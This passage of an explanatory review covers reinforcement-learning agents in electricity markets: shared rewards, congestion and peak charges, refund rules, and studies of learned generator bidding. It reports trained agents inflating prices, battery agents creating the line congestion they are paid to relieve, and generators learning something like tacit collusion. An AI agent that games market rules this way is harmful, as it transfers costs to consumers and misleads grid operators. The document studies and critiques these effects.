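The base reward includes the agent's own profit, along with credit for reducing the grid's imbalance and for trading with other members. The system factor rises when the public indicators improve. The contribution factor measures how much the agent's own actions helped, partly by the change in imbalance they caused. The penalties apply to unmet demand and to trade with the outside grid, and the penalty on outside trade grows when the market is badly out of balance.

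These agents train separately but share information and part of their objective, so their training is coordinated without a central critic. Salazar-Peña and colleagues chose a partly shared reward because, they argue, agents trained on profit alone often withhold supply or ignore network limits.

One of the indicators behind the system factor, called social welfare, is a poor guide to the common good. It is the sum of each trade's price multiplied by its quantity, which is the market's turnover. If the price doubles and members trade the same amount, the indicator doubles too, although buyers have lost exactly what sellers have gained.

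### How close separate training came

Salazar-Peña and colleagues compared three ways of training. In fully central training, one network receives all observations and controls all eight members. Partly central training uses a central critic. In fully separate training, each agent has its own critic and receives only its own observations.

They combined each of these with the algorithms PPO, APPO and SAC. APPO is a version of PPO that gathers experience in parallel and corrects for some of it coming from slightly older policies. SAC gives agents a bonus for acting unpredictably so that they explore more. The table shows the average daily reward and, in brackets, its share of the best result for a fully central controller.

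| Algorithm | Fully central | Partly central | Fully separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,099 (98.6%) | 3,005 (95.6%) | 2,743 (87.2%) |
| APPO | 3,144 (100%) | 3,097 (98.5%) | 2,998 (95.4%) |
| SAC | 3,140 (99.9%) | 3,158 (100.5%) | 55 (1.7%) |

Separate training worked well with APPO and failed with SAC. The researchers suggest that the market becomes too unpredictable to learn from when every agent explores at random and no common critic stabilizes training.

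The paper reports that the best fully separate result was 91.7 per cent of the central benchmark. This figure is close to the separate agents' average reward divided by the central controller's highest reward, 3,272. Dividing average by average gives 95.4 per cent, and highest by highest gives 99.1 per cent.

These percentages don't measure how much of the possible saving the agents achieved. The reward mixes profit with several other goals, and there is no result for untrained agents or idle batteries as a baseline. The central benchmark is a trained network, not an exact optimiser, and SAC with a central critic scored slightly higher than this benchmark.

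All nine combinations used the same indicators and reward, so the experiment can't show whether the indicators helped, or whether agents rewarded only for profit would have done worse. The "fully separate" agents also had some central help. For each combination, the researchers ran ten versions of the whole market side by side, copied the networks from the best versions and adjusted the settings of the worst. Independent owners could not do this without comparing results.

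### Prices and grid stability

The differences are larger in the market itself. The next table compares the algorithm the researchers chose for each way of training. A negative balance means that the members together were short of electricity. The last row shows the typical distance from perfect balance, calculated here as a root mean square that combines the average imbalance with its variation.

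| Measure | Fully central (APPO) | Partly central (SAC) | Fully separate (APPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average local price | 111 | 119 | 254 |
| Share of trade between members | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Average hourly balance, kWh | −4.5 | +46.5 | −58.0 |
| Standard deviation of the balance, kWh | 57.4 | 93.5 | 39.1 |
| Typical distance from balance, kWh | 58 | 104 | 70 |

Salazar-Peña and colleagues emphasise that separate training gave the steadiest balance. They report 31 per cent less variation than with partly central training, but by their figures the reduction is 58 per cent compared with partly central training and 32 per cent compared with central control. A grid operator can plan for a steady shortage more easily than an erratic one, but separately trained agents were typically further from balance than the central controller.

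The local price more than doubled under separate training. Members used 9 per cent of their available flexibility, compared with 23 per cent under central control. The researchers think the agents kept their batteries full and bid high because they were unsure of finding supply. Withholding energy to raise the price would look much the same, and members of this size could profit from it. Retraining one agent for profit while the others stayed fixed would help distinguish these explanations.

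The study reports neither the group bill nor the generation cost, but the heavier reliance on the outside grid probably raised the group bill.

In another test with up to 34 agents, the researchers measured training time but not how well the larger groups performed. With APPO and 34 agents, separate training took 149 minutes and central training took 159, so training separately saved little time at that size.

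### Charging for the price effect

Agents in this market cooperate because their developer gave them a reward that includes the market's condition. An owner could observe the same indicators but train an agent purely for profit. A payment rule can still influence that agent's behavior, because it changes the bill the agent is trained to lower.

A strategic buyer responds to p + qᵢp′ and leaves out (Q − qᵢ)p′, the rise in everyone else's bills. If the operator charges it that amount for each extra unit, its marginal cost becomes

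p + qᵢp′ + (Q − qᵢ)p′ = p + Qp′,

which is the group's marginal cost. In the earlier example of a 1,000 MWh market, the charge would be about 20 dollars per MWh.

The charge changes as the agent buys more, so the operator has to add it up unit by unit. Let R be what all the others buy. The charge then adds up to R[p(Q) − p(R)], and with the electricity itself the agent pays

qᵢp(Q) + R[p(Q) − p(R)] = Qp(Q) − Rp(R).

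An agent's payment is the group's bill with the agent minus the group's bill without it. It works like a contribution reward paid in real money, where the default action is to buy nothing.

A price-taker also ignores its own small effect on the price, so the correct charge for it is Qp′. This charge is the same for every buyer, so the operator can just announce a higher price. *Price-Coordinated Mean Field Games with State Augmentation for Decentralized Battery Charging* (Al Dandachly, Gao and Malhamé, 2026) helps show how this would work. It models an unlimited number of similar batteries that face a price α(x), where x is their average charging power. (In the full model, the price depends on the gap between x and a target set by the grid operator.) Each battery also has private costs for missing its target charge and for changing its power quickly.

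Al Dandachly and colleagues prove that this market has exactly one equilibrium for any continuous, rising price function. On average, the batteries then minimise their private costs plus the area under the price curve. That area is not their electricity bill, which is xα(x). To make them minimise the bill instead, the operator would have to announce the price

α(x) + xα′(x),

and the same theorem applies if this adjusted price is also continuous and rising. A battery would need only its own state and a forecast of the average, and nobody would have to collect private data for training.

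### What makes the charge hard to set

Real prices rise in steps, so no slope p′ gives the right charge. The operator could instead rerun the auction without each agent in turn and compare the bills. That requires everyone's bids, and a neighbourhood of 1,200 homes would need 1,200 extra auctions in every period.

The agent also has to know the charge before it acts. The operator must therefore forecast total demand, including how the agents will respond to the charge, as a retailer does when it announces tomorrow's hourly prices.

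The charge depends on whose bills it takes into account. Suppose a group buys 10 MWh in the same 1,000 MWh market, and one member's agent buys 1 MWh of that. Each extra MWh the agent buys raises the other members' bills by 18 cents, compared with about 20 dollars for all buyers together. A small community has little to gain from charging its members for their effect on the wholesale price, because most of the benefit would go to outsiders.

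Even a perfect charge would lower only the group bill, and it could raise the generation cost. Price-takers already minimise the generation cost without a charge, and a strategic buyer would need a payment of qᵢp′ per unit to offset its incentive to buy less.

### Returning the money without undoing the incentive

Members will want the money from the charge back, and the example of ten homes choosing between periods A and B shows why returning it needs care. The group's cost is lowest with five homes in each period. Each home in period A then pays 0.5 for electricity and a charge of 0.4, because it raises four neighbours' bills by 0.1 each. The operator collects 2.0 in charges.

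The table compares ways to use this money. The last column shows what a home in period B would pay if it moved to period A.

| Rule | Home in A pays | Home in B pays | Home in B pays after moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Charge, no refund | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Charge, equal refunds | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Charge, refunds that ignore the home's own choice | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

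With equal refunds, every home pays less than 1, the amount it paid when all ten crowded into period A. But a home that moves to period A increases the total charge and gets a tenth of the increase back, which removes its reason to stay in period B.

The operator can avoid this by calculating each home's refund as if that home had chosen period B. The home's own choice then has no effect on its refund, and no home gains by moving. But the refunds add up to only 1.6, so 0.4 is left over. If the operator refunded the remainder in proportion to what homes paid, part of the original problem would return.

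Equal refunds do little harm in a large group. With a thousand homes split evenly between the periods, a home that switched periods would change its own refund by only 0.001. The greater danger is that homes leave the scheme to avoid the charge, because they would then pay 0.6 in period A, less than under any rule with a charge.

### A community that pays for shifted use

The payment is much simpler when the outside price is fixed. In *Explicit Reward Mechanisms for Local Flexibility in Renewable Energy Communities*, Stegen, Allard and colleagues (2026) simulate 20 households that buy from a retailer at 40 cents per kWh and sell to it at 10. Trading within the community costs the seller and the buyer 1 cent each.

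If a household moves a kWh of use from an hour when the community is importing to an hour when it has a solar surplus, the community saves 40 cents, gives up 10 cents of export income and incurs 2 cents in fees. The operator pays the household the full 28 cents, so both gain from the same shifts. Once the surplus is gone, shifting more use into that hour has no value, which is why the operator also limits the quantity:

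1. The operator announces how much surplus it wants members to use in each hour and how much importing it wants them to avoid.
2. Each household works out which shifts would earn it the most after allowing for discomfort, and offers them.
3. The operator divides its request among the households that made offers.
4. The households plan again within these limits. The operator subtracts what they have shifted and repeats the process until it needs no more or receives no more offers.

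Households reveal their offers and usual consumption, but not their room temperatures or how charged their car batteries are. The table compares a year of this procedure with a central planner. The saving is relative to the total cost of about €7,900 when households neither share electricity nor shift their use.

| Method | Bill | Discomfort | Total | Share of the planner's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
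| Central planner | €5,243 | €188 | €5,431 | 100% |
| Offers to the operator | €5,576 | €36 | €5,612 | 93% |
| Offers, after each home first uses its own solar power | €5,412 | €802 | €6,214 | 68% |

Stegen and colleagues emphasise the bills, which were 6.35 per cent above the planner's with offers alone and 3.22 per cent above when homes used their own solar power first. When discomfort is also counted, offers alone do better, with a total 3.3 per cent above the planner's, compared with 14.4 per cent when homes used their own solar power first, because that rule made cars wait much longer for a full charge.

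The researchers tried dividing the operator's request equally, in proportion to the offers, or equally in several rounds until no offers remained. The choice hardly affected who benefited, which depended mainly on the devices a household owned. Households could run heat pumps and water boilers at midday because a slightly warmer room or tank did not count as discomfort.

The simulated households made honest offers. In practice, dividing the request in proportion to offers would reward exaggeration, since a household could claim a larger share and then deliver only what suited it. A household could also overstate its usual consumption to get paid for a shift it never made. The simulated households also did not have to learn, because an optimiser planned each day for them with a perfect forecast.

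### Selfish buildings in the ALEX market

Some markets coordinate their members without an added payment. ALEX, the Autonomous Local Energy eXchange, is an auction in which neighbouring buildings learn nothing from one another's bids. The price falls as supply grows relative to demand, and it always stays between the grid's buying and selling prices. A building can therefore buy surplus energy cheaply at midday, store it, and sell it at a higher price in the evening.

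May and Musilek (2024), in *Transactive Local Energy Markets Enable Community-Level Resource Coordination Using Individual Rewards*, simulated a year with 17 buildings that each minimised their own bill. They used a search algorithm with perfect foresight rather than trained agents. It calculated each building's best plan in turn, given the others' plans, repeating until the plans hardly changed.

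Batteries smoothed the community's load even without the market. When each building used its battery only to limit its own trade with the grid and smooth its own load, the average daily peak fell from 25.6 to 20.0 kW. ALEX lowered it only slightly more, to 19.4 kW, and the year's highest peak was the same with or without the market. The market had a larger effect on surplus power. Average daily exports fell from 77 kWh with idle batteries to 26 kWh with separately managed ones. ALEX reduced them to 12 kWh because buildings with spare battery capacity stored their neighbours' solar power.

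May (2024) then trained reinforcement learning agents for the same market in *Automated Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources using Local Energy Markets*. The agents could not see the future or exchange information, and each tried only to lower its own building's bill. They still reduced the swings in the community's load and came close to the results of the search algorithm. Their learning was not fully separate, because they were trained with a version of PPO that uses shared experience.

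These results show that self-interest can smooth a community's load when the price reflects local scarcity. May and Musilek did not compute a central benchmark, so it is unclear how close the buildings came to the lowest possible group bill. Each building's plan accounted for that building's effect on the price, so some may have withheld storage, as battery owners did on the neighbourhood platform with a similar pricing rule.

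### When a charge for the peak backfires

Many network operators already charge customers for their shared effect on the system's highest load. In *Playing with Peaks*, Shah and Marden (2025) compare two common methods. In California and Japan, some customers pay for their own highest use, whenever it occurs. In Texas and the United Kingdom, some pay for what they use when the whole system peaks, so each customer's bill depends on what the others do.

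In one example, two customers each need 6 units of electricity over two periods. Everyone else uses 12 units in the first period and nothing in the second. If the two customers are charged for their own peak use, each uses 3 units per period, and the system peaks at 18. If they are charged for what they use during the system's peak, both move all their use to the second period, and the peak stays at 12.

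The result changes when the customers do not know which period will be busy. Suppose the other 12 units have a 60 per cent chance of falling in the first period and a 40 per cent chance of falling in the second. Customers who pay for the system's peak again move everything to the second period, because it is less likely to be busy. If the second period turns out to be the busy one, the system peaks at 24.

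Shah and Marden judge each method by the highest peak that could occur, which matters to an operator that must build enough capacity to meet it. The charge on the system's peak still does better on average in this example, at 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 24 = 16.8, compared with 18.

They also propose a progressive charge on use at the system's peak, which rises faster than the amount used. If it rises with the square, a customer who uses *a* units in the first period minimises

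0.6a² + 0.4(6 − a)²,

and so uses 2.4 units in the first period and 3.6 in the second. Spreading the load in this way protects the customer, and therefore the system, against a wrong guess.

| Charge based on | Peak when the busy period is known | Highest peak when it is uncertain | Average peak when it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own peak | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| System's peak | 12 | 24 | 16.8 |
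| System's peak, rising with the square | 12 | 19.2 | 17.8 |

Shah and Marden prove that, for a family of forecasts similar to this one, a progressive charge never produces a higher worst-case peak than the ordinary charge on the system's peak, as long as electricity itself costs the same in every period. Whether this holds for all forecasts is still open.

The customers play an equilibrium and do not learn. But agents trained on the same records of past peaks would probably make the same guess about the next peak and crowd into the same hour. A reliable public forecast would remove the guesswork and lower the highest peak from 24 to 12 without changing the charge.

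## Generators and other sellers that learn to bid

The charges and shared rewards described so far lead agents to account for the costs they impose on other buyers. Among sellers, the same approach can hurt consumers, because each agent then accounts for the income its rivals lose when prices fall.

That lost income is the sellers' version of (Q − qᵢ)p′, the term missing from independent learners' rewards. Training rival generators on a shared reward trains them to maximise their joint profit, and so to act as a cartel.

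Suppose ten generators each sell 100 MWh at a price of 50 dollars per MWh and a cost of 30 dollars per MWh, and each MWh they withhold raises the price by 3 cents. Independent learning would protect buyers here, because a generator that withholds 1 MWh gives up 20 dollars of profit and gains only about 3 dollars on its remaining sales. But its rivals gain 27 dollars, so the ten together come out about 10 dollars ahead. If a plant outside the group supplies the missing MWh at a cost of 50 dollars, buyers pay 30 dollars more and the total generation cost rises by 20 dollars.

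### Prices above cost in the day-ahead auction

Pan and colleagues tested independent learners on a model of the British grid with 66 generators: 14 nuclear, 23 coal and 29 gas. Each agent chose a markup (the ratio of its bid to its cost) between 1 and 2. The agents used PPO or SAC, with either separate networks or one shared network.

On 36 test days, PPO agents raised the average day-ahead price to 1.50 times its level under truthful bidding when they shared a neural network, and to 1.56 times when they had separate ones. Generation cost changed by less than 1 per cent, so nearly all of the increase was a transfer from buyers to generators. The price ratios were lower on a 73-generator test grid (1.07 to 1.10) and on a model of the Australian grid (1.23 to 1.29).

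The British generators could have earned more by all bidding at twice their cost. But when Pan and colleagues changed one generator's markup at a time, profit peaked at markups of about 1.5 to 1.7 and never exceeded the profit from the learned bids. Many generators have almost no effect on the price when they raise only their own bids. The nuclear units, for example, are among the 16 cheapest, which can together supply 19.2 gigawatts. Demand is nearly always higher than that, so a more expensive plant sets the price.

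The price ratios in the paper are more reliable than its profit totals, which are hard to reconcile. Pan and colleagues report that learning raised total profit by £643 million with a shared network and £917 million with separate ones. They give £697 million for the case where everyone bids at twice cost, although that case should be the most profitable of the three. They also switch between pounds and dollars.

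Even the average markup of 1.5 should be interpreted with some caution, because it is the middle of the permitted range, near where untrained agents start. On the 73-generator grid, where the range was 1 to 1.4, the average markups ended at 1.19 and 1.21, also near the middle. But on the two non-British grids, the generators that set the price learned to bid closer to cost, and total profit fell during training. The untrained agents had in effect all been bidding high by accident, and competition partly reversed this.

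### Bids that training never corrected

In the balancing market, the operator adjusts output every half-hour to match actual demand. Generators have already sold most of their output at the day-ahead price, so the balancing price applies only to deviations from the schedule. The typical change in demand within an hour was 214 megawatts, less than 1 per cent of average demand.

Pan and colleagues tried 21 markups for each of the 30 generators on the day-ahead schedule, while the others bid at cost. Bidding at cost was most profitable for 19 of them, and none could gain more than $230,000 a day by bidding higher. Bidding twice their cost lost money for 27 of the 30, up to $8 million a day, and their rivals gained almost exactly what they lost.

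Bids moved towards cost in training, though by very different amounts. The table gives average markups, which started between 1.48 and 1.61 for the scheduled generators. The other 36 generators never ran, so their bids could not affect anyone's profit.

| Training method | Scheduled generators, after training | Generators that never ran, before training | Generators that never ran, after training |
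|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared network | 1.04 | 1.52 | 1.03 |
| PPO, separate networks | 1.24 | 1.48 | 1.49 |
| SAC, shared network | 1.40 | 1.57 | 1.47 |
| SAC, separate networks | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.51 |

When each generator had its own network, those that never ran kept roughly their initial markups because they had nothing to learn from. When the generators shared a network, training on the scheduled generators' experience lowered the idle generators' bids too. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against treating idle generators' bids as strategies. A simulated generator may bid 50 per cent above its cost only because its network produced that bid before training.

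The reserve market, where the operator pays generators to keep capacity ready to respond within 10 or 30 minutes, is a starker case. The operator requires reserves equal to 5 per cent of forecast demand for each response time. All 66 generators could gain £9.05 million a day by raising their reserve bids together, but one acting alone could gain at most £0.08 million. Most generators that raised their bids alone had no change in profit, and the largest loss was £0.32 million a day. The joint increase changed the generation cost by less than 0.001 per cent.

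After training, the agents earned between £0.56 million and £3.69 million a day more than under truthful bidding. This is little evidence that they learned to find the joint gain, because untrained networks, which bid at random, already earned £2 million to £4.5 million more than truthful bidders, and none of the four methods improved on its starting point. Training reduced the daily profit of PPO with a shared network by £3.95 million. Most of the remaining profit came from energy sales, and reserve payments contributed £0.51 million to £1.63 million.

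Pan and colleagues did not train the generators on joint profit. A joint-profit reward would include the £9.05 million, but agents with separate networks might still miss it. If one generator raises its price while its rivals offer reserves for free, the operator buys from the rivals, so the group's profit hardly changes. A shared network would make the gain easier to find, because each update changes many bids at once. Combining a joint reward with a shared network is therefore probably the most dangerous option for buyers.

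### Batteries that create the congestion they relieve

Independent learning does not protect buyers when an agent can profit by creating demand for its own service. In Pan and colleagues' flexibility market, the operator of a Swiss local network adds up the expected flow on a line, including any charging that battery owners say they plan to do. If the flow would exceed 98 per cent of the line's rating, the operator pays the owners of batteries behind the line to reduce it.

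With the batteries idle, the operator needed help in 43 of the 864 test hours, and never more than 0.43 megawatts. In one set-up, the 12 batteries behind the line could supply almost six times that much, so competition kept the price near its floor. The agents instead profited by planning to charge when the line was busy, which increased the overload that the operator then paid them to relieve.

With 24 owners trained using SAC and a shared network, the operator bought help in 18.7 per cent of hours instead of 5.0 per cent. With 34 owners, the share rose from 4.9 to 15.4 per cent. Across the four training methods, more than 80 per cent of the energy the operator bought would have been unnecessary under truthful bidding.

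The remedy was for the operator to leave out the charging that the learning agents had added when it measured the need for help. Daily purchases in the 34-owner market then fell from about 3.2 MWh to 0.15 MWh, and each agent's daily return fell from about 118 Swiss francs to 1 franc. Lower bids would not have solved the problem because the agents were already bidding close to the floor.

The low prices were also partly luck, because the agents never found the much higher bids that would have been profitable. With every rival bidding the floor price, one owner could still sell 2.53 MWh over the test period at 9,900 francs per MWh, about 66 times the floor.

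### Agents that learn to punish low bids

Pan and colleagues' generators had little chance to learn to collude. They saw their own plant's condition and public forecasts or schedules, but not a history of market prices, so they could hardly tell whether a rival had undercut them. Agents that remember past prices can base their bids on what rivals seem to have done, and may then learn tacit collusion, in which sellers keep profits high at buyers' expense without any agreement.

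*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) looked for this in a small simulated market with seven locations and four generators of 35 to 42 megawatts each. After each auction, an agent saw its own sales and profit and the price at every location, but not its rivals' bids. It then chose how steeply its next bid should rise above its cost. Training lasted 100,000 auctions, all with the same demand and costs.

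Each agent's reward was its own profit. The critics used in training could draw on joint market information, so the training was not fully independent. The agents did not communicate when they bid.

The researchers trained agents in 18 versions of the market, covering three levels of demand and three degrees of difference in generators' costs, each with and without limits on the power lines. Without line limits, prices were only modestly above the competitive level. Total capacity was 157 megawatts and demand never exceeded 96, so buyers could always do without any one generator. Prices were much higher with line limits, especially when demand was high and costs were similar.

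High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, since a generator behind a full power line can charge more without anyone's cooperation. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore chose three suspicious cases, all with line limits, and put each through three tests:

1. They forced one generator to bid for the highest immediate profit, given its rivals' latest bids, and watched whether the rivals cut their own bids for a while and later returned to high ones.
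2. They retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit, which should make collusion much harder to sustain.
3. They let the generators take turns switching to their most profitable immediate bid. If the learned bids were collusive, the first to switch should gain, but all should end up worse off as the others followed.

Both low-demand cases passed the first and third tests. In one, two of the three rivals punished the low bidder while the third barely reacted. The medium-demand case passed neither test, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute its high prices to the generators' position on the grid.

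The second test is less convincing. The paper predicted that short-sighted agents would bid lower, but their bids did not fall consistently. It still counts the test as support in the two low-demand cases, because rivals no longer punished a low bidder. An agent without memory cannot respond to what a rival did earlier, so that result was almost guaranteed. The continued high bids suggest that much of the price increase did not depend on collusion, which the paper partly accepts.

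The first test can also be read more innocently, since a generator that cuts its bid after a rival does may just be trying to keep its sales. The third test helps distinguish the two readings because it shows that the generators would earn less if each kept pursuing immediate profit.

These results are decent evidence that agents can learn something like tacit collusion when there are few sellers, limited power line capacity and a market that repeats under identical conditions. They are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because the researchers deliberately picked the cases that looked most suspicious. The results also don't show that low demand favours collusion, because only one case with higher demand was tested.

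### Training one agent to exploit the others

Researchers often stop training when profits level off and treat the result as an equilibrium. Xu, Jing and Pan (2026) argue in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* that this is unsafe because profits can also level off when training has gone wrong.

A generator usually offers its output in several blocks, each priced at least as high as the one before. A neural network's raw outputs need not follow this rule, so developers often sort or cap them. If the cap is 100 dollars, raw outputs of 110 and 150 both become bids of 100, and the profit doesn't show which way to adjust the network. Sorting produces the same bid from all six orderings of three different prices. Xu and colleagues instead have the network produce positive price increases and add them up, which gives a valid bid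 without these distortions.

Researchers check whether trained agents are near an equilibrium by measuring exploitability. They train one agent at a time against frozen rivals and record how much its profit rises, as in the retraining test described earlier. If no agent can gain more than a small amount ε, the policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. In a simulated market on a standard 39-location grid, Xu and colleagues found a maximum exploitability of 1.266 per cent and an average of about 0.20 per cent.

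These figures are lower bounds, because the retrained agent may miss its best response. In a separate test with a single learner, the same bidding method earned 3.26 per cent less than the theoretical maximum profit, a larger gap than any the exploitability test found. The test could fail badly in a case like the Swiss batteries, where retraining in small steps would miss the much higher bids that are profitable. Researchers can check for this by trying a wide range of fixed bids, as Pan and colleagues did, or, in a small market, by calculating the best response exactly, as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did.

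Measured exploitability also depends on whether the researcher freezes the rivals' policies or only their latest bids. Suppose four generators collude by punishing anyone who bids low. If their bids are fixed, a low bid looks profitable because nobody reacts. But rivals with fixed policies still respond to what they observe, and the punishment can wipe out the gain, so a collusive group could have an exploitability close to zero. A deviation that is profitable against fixed bids but not against fixed policies would be a warning sign of collusion.

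### Competition through investment

Generators can also raise prices by building too little. *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2025) models investment decisions in a simplified Italian electricity system. Companies in the model always offer electricity at its running cost, so they cannot inflate their daily bids. They compete by deciding which power plants and batteries to build, and by bidding for long-term contracts that guarantee part of their income.

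The 16 agents used independent PPO. In a typical run, they first built far too much, which pushed prices down and caused large losses. They then cut investment until they made a profit, and often kept cutting until electricity became scarce.

This method does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium, so Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues compared 58 training runs with different settings. They expected well-trained competitors to earn a low but positive total profit, since high profits should attract new plants and any company can avoid losses by not investing. They also checked whether further plants would have been profitable, how evenly capacity was spread, and how agents from different runs performed against one another. The settings mattered a great deal, and allowing larger policy updates or using less data for each update raised total profits.

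A check like this is necessary, but judging runs partly by low profit builds the competitive result into the model. If independent learners tend to hold back investment, this procedure would favour the settings where they do this least. The model can still help compare policies on the assumption that companies compete, but it isn't evidence that independent learning makes them compete.

The same group later used the model in *EU-ETS under attack?* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) to study an Italian proposal to remove the carbon price from gas plants' bids and recover the cost through consumers' tariffs. The main results again come from independent learners. With moderate support for renewables and storage, the measure lowered consumers' total costs by 14.9 per cent in the early years and 2.0 per cent in the later ones. Over the whole period, 2025 to 2040, costs were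 8.8 per cent lower and emissions 24.6 per cent higher.

As a check, the study repeated this scenario with MAPPO, using a shared critic that saw every agent's observations but estimated each agent's reward separately. Over three runs per method, costs, emissions and profits were similar. The main difference was that companies built more offshore wind under MAPPO and more solar under independent learning. Sharing information did not lead the companies to act as a cartel, which makes sense because each was still trained on its own profit. They also could not raise their daily bids, so this is a weaker test of collusion than the four-generator market.

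Under both methods, profits stayed above the near-zero level expected with perfect competition. Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues offer several reasons, including the small number of companies, imperfect training and implicit coordination from agents training repeatedly under the same conditions. They do not separate these causes, so some of the profit may reflect a mild form of the behaviour that Seredyński and Tsaousoglou looked for.

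### Shared training and competition law

Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues prefer independent learning partly because a shared critic requires competitors to share information. In their 2025 paper, they note that markets discourage or strictly prohibit companies from explicitly sharing information and strategies. A researcher who simulates every company can still use a shared critic, but real rivals that pooled their data to train bidding agents would be sharing information explicitly, even if each agent later bid alone.

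Seredyński and Tsaousoglou point out that the law strictly prohibits cartels, but that tacit collusion is harder to deal with. Nobody instructed their agents to collude, and the agents exchanged no messages while bidding, so an investigator looking for an agreement between the companies would find little.
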